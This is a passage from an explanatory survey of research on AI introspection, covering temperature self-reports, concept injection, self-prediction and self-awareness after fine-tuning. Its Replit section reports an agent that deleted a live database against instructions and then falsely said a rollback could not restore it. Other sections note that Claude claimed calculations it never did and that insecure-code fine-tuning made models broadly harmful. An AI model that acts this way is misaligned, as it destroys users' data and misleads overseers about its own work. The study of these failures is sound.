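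$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three possible next tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, after rounding. At 1.5, they are 56%, 29% and 15%, so unlikely tokens turn up much more often.

The software applies the temperature after the last layer, so for the same text the layers compute the same scores at any temperature. The model's only evidence of its temperature is therefore the tokens that the software has already picked, which anyone else can read too.

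Comșa and Shanahan tested Gemini at a low temperature of 0.5 and a high temperature of 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. Telling Gemini that it had a temperature helped only sometimes. At the low setting it correctly answered "relatively low", but at the high setting it rambled and denied having the parameter. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents", called the imagery unconventional, and answered HIGH.

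This is the case they count as minimal introspection under their lightweight definition. They didn't measure how often Gemini was right, but they say it sometimes wasn't. They aimed to clarify what should count as introspection.

Song and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the original Gemini models were no longer available. Nine prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which gave 567 self-judgment trials per model.

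All four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. The subject of the sentence mattered less than the style, but three of the four models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence to all four models, along with the style and subject the prompt had asked for, and asked whether the model that wrote it was set to a high or low temperature. A model that could detect its own temperature should have done better on its own sentences, but the models did no better than guessing on either their own sentences or one another's.

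The outside models were guessing too, so Aoki and colleagues overstate this result when they say it shows that a different model can infer the temperature from the text.

A model could in principle have an advantage over other models here. In the example above, the least likely token turns up about nine times as often at a temperature of 1.5 as at 0.5. When a model rereads its own sentence, it computes scores much like the ones the software sampled from, so it might detect that the software picked too many unlikely words. A different model would compute different scores. Song and colleagues found no sign that models use this information.

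The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Two-thirds of the prompts asked for a factual or crazy sentence. A model that always answers HIGH after a crazy sentence will be right about half the time on those sentences, however well it can judge the neutral ones. When no model can do a task, their scores are little help in judging which has better access to the temperature. A test with longer texts and only neutral prompts would be fairer. But the first experiment shows that changing a single word in the prompt can change the answer, so a model's report of its temperature is not reliable when obtained this way.

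Whether to call this introspection is still disputed. Zakharova (2025) argues in *Missing the Subject* that a related "lightweight" account is too permissive and leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection. On that account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour.

### How Claude says it adds

A model's explanation of its own reasoning is harder to check, because researchers first have to find out what the model did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for its MLPs that uses 30 million features, many of which people can label, and traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the replacement only approximates Claude, they checked their conclusions by suppressing or adding features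 in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another finds its last digit. The estimate only has to narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

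When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method is correct, but it isn't the one they had found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding to predict the right answers. Training rewarded both skills, but nothing required Claude's explanation to match the method it used.

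Other models also seem to add in ways that schoolbook carrying would describe poorly. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers.

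If Claude had written out the addition step by step before answering, its account might have been accurate, because the written steps would have been part of how it got the answer. Even then, written steps don't always match the computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it gave the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

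The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the addition case, because the method captures only part of what Claude computes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. So these cases show that Claude's explanations can be wrong, but not how often.

Some of a model's statements about itself do depend on what happens inside it. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer questions by default, and that features for familiar names switch this off. Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but says it doesn't have enough information about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. "I don't know who that is" is therefore better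 grounded than Claude's claim that it "carried the 1" in an addition. It can still fail, because Claude sometimes recognises a name without knowing anything else about the person, and then makes something up.

### The Replit agent and its "confession"

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's account that the agent then told him Replit's rollback function couldn't restore a database and that the agent had destroyed every version, though the rollback actually worked.

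Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would also undo changes to the database. If that page had been in the agent's context, the agent could have quoted it. Lemkin's posts don't show whether it was. If it wasn't, the agent would have had to answer from what it had learned in training, and many database deletions are permanent.

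The guide also said that a rollback resets the AI's conversation. After a full rollback, an agent asked about a deletion it caused may therefore have no record of it.

The agent also explained its actions by saying that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Fortune writes that the agent "admitted" this, along with running unauthorised commands and ignoring instructions. A log would show the commands and the conversation would show the instructions, so the agent could have read both in its context, but neither would show that it had panicked. People who have made a terrible mistake often write that they panicked, and the agent may have produced that explanation because it is common.

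Lemkin's requests may have encouraged this. He asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale and, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. A model given such a request is likely to write something remorseful, whatever caused the mistake.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. Doing so in the chat might not have helped, since the model would only have generated another answer, whereas trying the rollback showed whether it worked.

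### Grok's reasons for its suspension

On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked Grok why, it gave at least three incompatible answers, which Gizmodo (2025) collected. One was that X had suspended it for inappropriate posts. Another, which Gizmodo knew only from screenshots it couldn't verify, was that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. A third was that it had never been suspended and the rumour was probably misinformation.

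AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports further explanations from Grok for its suspension, including technical bugs and answers that users had flagged as incorrect. Grok told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters, and that Musk and xAI were "constantly fiddling with my settings". Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

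Musk was very probably right that Grok didn't know why X had suspended its account, though he had an interest in playing the story down. The suspension applied to an account and needn't have changed Grok's weights, and a model doesn't run between requests, so it has no experience of a gap to report later. Unless someone put X's reason in its context, Grok could only guess or repeat what other people had written. This also makes the flat denial easier to understand, because a model is running whenever it answers a question.

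People can also mistake a chatbot's guess for an official reason. Gizmodo attributes the phrase "inappropriate posts" to X, while AFP reports that no official explanation was available. The same phrase appears in one of Grok's replies, so it isn't clear whether X ever gave this reason.

An earlier incident shows more clearly what a model can and can't learn from its system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. Grok could have quoted its system prompt, changed or not. But when the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have changed it, Grok named Musk as "most likely". A prompt doesn't normally record who edited it, so this was a guess based on what people had written about Musk and xAI. The company later said it would publish the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. That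 lets outsiders check Grok's account of the text, but they still have to rely on xAI to learn who changed it.

These are the main claims the two systems made, with the evidence that could settle each one:

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The Replit agent deleted the database | The log of its commands and their results |
| The agent had instructions not to change anything | The conversation |
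| A rollback couldn't restore the data | Replit's guide, or trying the rollback |
| The agent panicked | No ordinary log |
| X suspended Grok over its posts on Gaza | X's own records of the decision |
| An update in July loosened Grok's filters | xAI's record of changes |

The model could have reported the contents of any of these records if someone had put them in its context. The claim about panic is the only one without such a record. To find out why the agent ran the command, researchers would have to rerun the agent with parts of the conversation changed, or study its activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a model doing addition.

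### How far people are similar

People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own minds. Comșa and Shanahan cite several writers who doubt that introspection gives people direct access to their mental states, including the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 paper "Telling More Than We Can Know". On this kind of view, people work out their own reasons much as they work out other people's. Someone who snaps at a colleague may blame lack of sleep because that is a common reason for snapping, and would say the same about anyone else.

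This resembles the Replit agent's claim that it panicked, since both accounts sound plausible but may not depend on what happened. It is also a reason not to demand perfect accuracy from models, and Song and colleagues cite the same paper to make this point.

The comparison has two limits. First, a person who explains their behaviour by a common human reason is at least using a theory about humans. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a good description of the way many people add, but Claude adds differently. Second, people remember more of an event than a transcript would contain. A different model, given the Replit agent's conversation and asked why it had deleted the database, could also say that it had panicked, although it hadn't deleted anything.

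Models are also much easier to test than people. A developer with the model and the full conversation can change one part of the input and rerun it hundreds of times, for example by removing the empty query results and counting how often the agent still deletes the database. A psychologist can't do this because there is no way to put a person back in exactly the same state.

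## Whether a model can detect its own momentary activations

Researchers can change a model's activations during a run and then ask it whether anything happened. Because they made the change, they can check its answer, which nobody could do when the Replit agent claimed to have panicked.

A model passes its activations, but not its weights, to later layers and, through the key-value cache, to later tokens. A disturbance in layer 30 could therefore affect what the model writes about itself.

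### Concept injection

Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations in one layer, just before the reply starts.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference is a vector $v$ that represents "bread".
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
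4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the vector to its activations in the same layer.

The last step replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. With three invented numbers per vector, "bread" might give (4, 1, 2) and the average of the other words (3, 1, 0), so $v$ is (1, 0, 2). At a strength of 2, an activation vector of (5, 3, 1) becomes (7, 3, 5). The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so someone who reads only the prompt can't tell which run is which.

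Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect one. Both Opus models date from 2025, so the 20% may not hold for Anthropic's current models.

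The order of the answer matters because a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects the injection. Saying "yes" before naming the concept is harder to explain, because the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought. The vector could still make the model more likely to say yes to anything, but Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. Opus 4.1 might also have claimed a detection because doing so let it talk about bread. But it still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

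The result depends a lot on the set-up. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 of 100.

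In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he injected the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, Claude more often said that it had meant the word and made up a reason. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. Claude hadn't chosen the word in either case, so it was wrong when it said that it had meant it.

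### Noticing an injection and naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main test on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts and a range of injection layers and strengths. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause, so the models reported a smaller share of all injections.

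Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Lederman and Mahowald checked this in only 30 runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. An underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 10% for Qwen or 6% for Llama would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false alarms. The detection rates are well above both of these false-alarm rates.

The models were much worse at naming the concept. Even at the best layer for naming, Qwen got it right in 13.9% of trials and Llama in 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word.

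Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and name the right concept only because the injection pushes them towards that word. Two further results with Qwen support this. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply on average, while correct ones came after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. And when the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen noticed it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. A model's correct answer of "bread" therefore adds little to the evidence that it introspected.

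Some of the yes answers probably also came from a bias toward saying yes. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. At layer 30, with the strongest injection tested, it said yes more often about itself. But it also reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lindsey's unrelated questions hadn't revealed such a bias in Claude, perhaps because they were less like the injection question.

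### How a disturbance can turn "no" into "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces part of the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates other features in the layers just after it, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model says "Yes".

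To test this, the researchers changed the gates directly. Resetting the top-ranked gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from runs with an injection into runs without one, Gemma reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

The evidence carriers are harder to isolate, because there are hundreds of thousands of them, each responding to different kinds of disturbance, and switching off a small group makes little difference. This suggests that the mechanism is more than a single "say yes" direction in the activations. If it were one direction, injecting the difference between two concepts, say "bread" minus "snow", and injecting the opposite, "snow" minus "bread", couldn't both lead to a yes. Both did in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma was good at detecting.

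Models seem to acquire this ability late in training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from several stages of training show that the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Assistant training may also hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests, detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

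This resembles the simple alarm that Singh and colleagues describe. Gemma's mechanism combines many signals, but the gates give only a general sign that something is abnormal.

### Injection or just an odd prompt

Singh and colleagues argue that the original test can't distinguish detecting a change to one's activations from noticing that something is unusual, because every trial with an injection involves both and the other trials involve neither. They added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. This prompt is unusual and pushes the model towards the concept, but nobody edits the model's activations.

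Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both did well on the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was odd. That test gave them no way to say that the prompt was the cause, so "injection" may have been the closest answer. The fairer version let them choose between no intervention, a change to the text, and a change to the activations. Llama then did about as well as guessing and mostly chose "activations", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test but failed this one.

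The models failed even though they could have read the odd instruction in their context. This makes it hard to believe that they were comparing the text with their activations to work out which had changed. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two cases apart. They also couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can inject anything into their activations.

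Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely put the injected concept into words. The dispute is partly about definitions. A model that says "something about my processing is unusual" may well be correctly reporting an internal fact. "Someone has changed my activations" is a stronger claim, and a model that also says this after an odd prompt has not shown that it can detect such a change.

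### Eight models that did no better than chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports a more negative result. It zeroed, scaled, added noise to or replaced activations while a model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, eight open models with up to 15 billion weights did no better than chance.

The main measure is the probability that a model's answer gives an altered run a higher score than an unaltered one, with ties counted as half. It was 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing. This very precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of runs, but on only two models, each with about 7 billion weights. The comparison of all eight models used only two questions per benchmark, so its results for the other six are much less precise.

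A simple classifier, or probe, could detect from the two models' activations whether a run had been altered, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other. Fine-tuning also enabled one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, to report the change. It correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones when tested on kinds of alteration that were not in its training data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen had given the same yes-or-no answer every time. Its stated confidence was more informative, because it tended to be lower on altered runs, and it scored 0.647 on the same scale.

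Several differences could explain why these models failed while Qwen3-235B and Claude sometimes succeeded. The models that failed were much smaller, many of the alterations didn't correspond to any concept, and the models had to answer in a strict data format. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, requiring a rigid format sharply reduced detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B. A model's failure to report a change may therefore depend as much on how researchers asked as on what the model could detect.

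### Saying where the change happened

Zou and colleagues used a task that avoids the problem of models that simply tend to say yes. A prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model has to give the label of the right word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't pick up clues from its own writing. These are the average results in per cent, where guessing among the ten positions would give 10%:

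| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

Small models can evidently do this kind of task, although Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. When the researchers put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting the concept, the models mostly didn't point to that word. An odd word in the text therefore wasn't enough to produce the same reports, which partly answers Singh and colleagues.

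The researchers found two small groups of attention heads that influence the answers. "Gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When they combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second position. Restoring the gate heads to their normal state suppressed reports of any position, even when the router heads still carried the position information.

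In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, switching off whole attention layers hardly affected detection, which seemed to depend mostly on the MLPs. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In Lindsey's set-up, the injection continues until the model answers, so the MLPs at that point receive the disturbance directly. In Zou and colleagues' task, the injection affects one earlier word, and only attention can carry information from that word to the answer.

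In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how difficult such a task is. They injected vectors into one of nine numbered sentences and compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a linear probe reading its activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score depended heavily on the layer, and fell to 37.7% when they injected the vector in layer 6 instead of layer 0.

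Even before any training, the probe could find the sentence from OLMo's activations 37.2% of the time. In other random networks, a strong injection was still detectable 256 tokens after the list of sentences. The architecture thus carries a trace of the injection forward without any training. To name the sentence, a trained model only has to connect this trace with a number. Its answer is a real report about its activations, but it doesn't show that the model could describe other parts of its computation, such as how it added two numbers.

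### Activations that nobody has tampered with

In everyday use, nobody injects anything into a model's activations, so the model may be able to infer an activation from the text instead of detecting it. Singh and colleagues found signs of this in a task by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. The labels were based on a direction in the activations that separated, for example, ethical from unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues used a direction based on randomly shuffled labels, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label. The original success may have come from the content of the input, as with belief dominance.

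Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report much smaller details, such as how active a particular hidden unit is at a particular token. Most of these tests used Llama 3.2 1B, with an added component that turned its final activations into a number, so the model didn't write the answer in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the unit's value during the run, reports for units in later layers mostly failed to follow the new value, except near the end of the text. The model had learned to estimate the unit's normal value from other signals that vary with it, which the researchers call "causal bypass".

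Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also training the model on runs in which they had replaced the unit's value at random and the model had to report the replacement. The reports then depended much more on the unit itself. The skill carried over to new token positions, but not to units or layers that the training hadn't covered, so the model would need more training to report those.

### Why this doesn't extend to the weights

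In these experiments, some models could report a strong disturbance to their activations, and some could locate it, though often unreliably. They were much worse at identifying what it was, and several couldn't distinguish it from an odd prompt. Training can improve these reports, at least for the kinds of activation it covers.

A concept injection can have the same effect as a change to the weights. If a developer added $\alpha v$ to $b_2$, the constant vector at the end of the textbook MLP, every token would get the same addition as from an injection at that point. A model that detects injections might therefore react to this change too, but it couldn't tell whether someone had changed a weight or injected a vector, because later layers would receive the same numbers in both cases. In the earlier example, the later layers receive only the total, (7, 3, 5), which doesn't show that (2, 0,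 4) came from $b_2$.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar case. The researchers trained a constant vector, added to Gemma 3 27B's activations at every token, to make the model better at detecting other injections. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't used in training. When the researchers injected nothing else, Gemma always answered that it detected no injected thought, even though the constant vector was still changing its activations. This shows that a model can treat a permanent change as normal, but it doesn't prove that Gemma couldn't have noticed the vector, because training had taught it to give this answer.

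A changed weight also affects every token whose computation uses it, while Lindsey's injections start partway through the prompt. The model in his test therefore has undisturbed activations from earlier in the prompt, which might help it notice the difference. After a weight change, the changed model processes the whole conversation and runs any computation that might detect the change.

Some changes to the weights leave nothing to detect. If a developer reordered an MLP's hidden units, the evidence carriers and gates in later layers would receive the same input as before. Even a model that Tang and colleagues had trained to report its hidden units would then answer incorrectly. If the reordering moved unit 24 to position 500, the model would answer a question about unit 24 with the activation of the unit now at position 500.

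## Whether a model can report behaviour it was trained into

Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its behaviour, so the symmetries don't show whether a model can describe that behaviour. Some models fine-tuned to have a new habit, such as preferring gambles to safe options, describe the habit correctly although nothing in their context mentions it. The information must have come through the weights, so these results are the strongest evidence that a model can report something about its weights.

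### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own replies. In a typical question, they quoted a prompt, such as the start of a sentence from Wikipedia, and asked what the second character of the model's reply would be. In others, they asked whether the reply would be an even number, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without first writing out the reply or any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the quoted prompt in a separate conversation and compared its reply with the prediction.

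Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks, then tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This practice might only have taught GPT-4o some general facts about its habits, which any other model could learn from the same examples. To test this, the researchers also trained models to predict each other. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on as many examples of Llama's behaviour, managed 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so Llama's advantage didn't come from being the stronger model. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. Only GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage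 in predicting itself, at 0.8 percentage points.

Two further results are hard to explain by memorised habits. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so the second character of its reply is "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no information about such percentages. On a test of this kind, a measure of the mismatch between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training. When GPT-4o was trained on Llama's behaviour, the mismatch between its predictions and Llama's actual probabilities was still 21.3.

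After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would reply to a prompt. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If GPT-4o had relied on stored facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

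### Self-simulation and where it stops working

Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the explanation. Suppose the question is "What would be the second character of your response to 'Near the summits of Mount'?" In its middle layers, the model may compute what it would write after those words, for example "Fuji", and later layers may then pick out the second character, "u". The model would then be doing much the same computation as when it writes "Fuji", but outputting only the "u".

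This would explain Llama's advantage over GPT-4o. When Llama processes the quoted prompt, it uses the same weights that would produce its real reply. GPT-4o uses its own weights, so it has to correct for the differences using what it has learned about Llama.

Self-simulation should fail when the reply is too long to compute in one forward pass, and the results fit this prediction. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

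Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Training models to predict their own behaviour also did not consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks where a model has to coordinate with a copy of itself.

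Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the training on four newer models, then tested whether a model that can predict one reply can also describe its general tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pushback in history compared with physics. They scored these descriptions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

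| Model | Predicting its reply to one prompt, before → after training | Describing its tendencies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training clearly taught the models to predict single replies, but it hardly improved their descriptions of their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar offer this hypothesis to explain the difference. A reply to one prompt forms within a forward pass, so training only has to connect that result to a report. A rate over hundreds of conversations doesn't occur in any single pass, so training has no such result to connect to a report.

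Whether self-simulation counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues accept that it involves privileged access but argue that it needn't involve any representation of the model's own states. Even the privileged access is doubtful under the test proposed by Song, Lederman and colleagues, which compares the model with any outsider who uses no more computation. An outsider who can run Llama can give it the prompt and look at the second character of its response, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict that character and is much more reliable. Binder and colleagues say their tasks have no practical use for this reason.

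### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data, size and much else, so Llama might predict Llama best only because no other model in the experiment resembled it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models. Some were almost identical, including a few versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training started.

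They chose a subject in which researchers can measure directly what a model should report. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference between two sentences is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

For "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", this should be positive. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, with "1" or "2" as the answer. They measured the model's reported preference as the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has privileged access, its reports should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

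On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed at least slightly, the correlation between the preferences they reported and those measured directly from their probabilities never rose above 0.25. Within the margin of error, a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models or other members of its family. The match with unrelated models was weaker by about 0.03. After adjustment for how similar each pair of models was, a model's match with itself was, if anything, lower than expected.

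Grammar might be an unusually hard subject, so they repeated the test with a simpler question about which of two words better continues a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no right answer that would lead all the models to agree. Again they found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities.

The models answered the grammar questions well above chance, so they weren't simply confused by them. They seem to use different information when they judge a sentence than when they assign it a probability. This may be partly because a sentence's probability depends on every token in it. To report its preference by self-simulation, a model would have to add up the tokens' log probabilities for each sentence and compare the totals, which is more work than finding the second letter of "Fuji".

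The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training. The missing experiment is to train Llama and a near-twin on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. If self-simulation is the right explanation, the twin should predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, because it would run the quoted prompt through nearly the same function.

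### Habits that the training never names

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe a general tendency they had been trained into, rather than predict their reply to a given prompt. They fine-tuned models on many choices such as one between a certain £50 and a coin flip for £120, with the gamble always the right answer. The training examples didn't say which option was risky or describe the model. Yet in a new conversation, with no examples in the context, the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking.

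Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused this setting and two others from Betley's work. In one, they trained models to write insecure code. In the other, they trained models on a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. They then asked the insecure-code models "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and asked the game-trained models which of ten listed words they wanted the user to say.

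These models couldn't have copied the answer from a training sentence about themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that this leaves at least two possibilities. The models might have access to their new habit, or the training that instilled the habit might also have taught them to describe themselves in a way that matches it.

If a self-description depends on the behaviour, it should change when further training reverses the behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They first fine-tuned the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, either of which can make a model broadly harmful, and then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models'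 replies were and asked the models to rate themselves.

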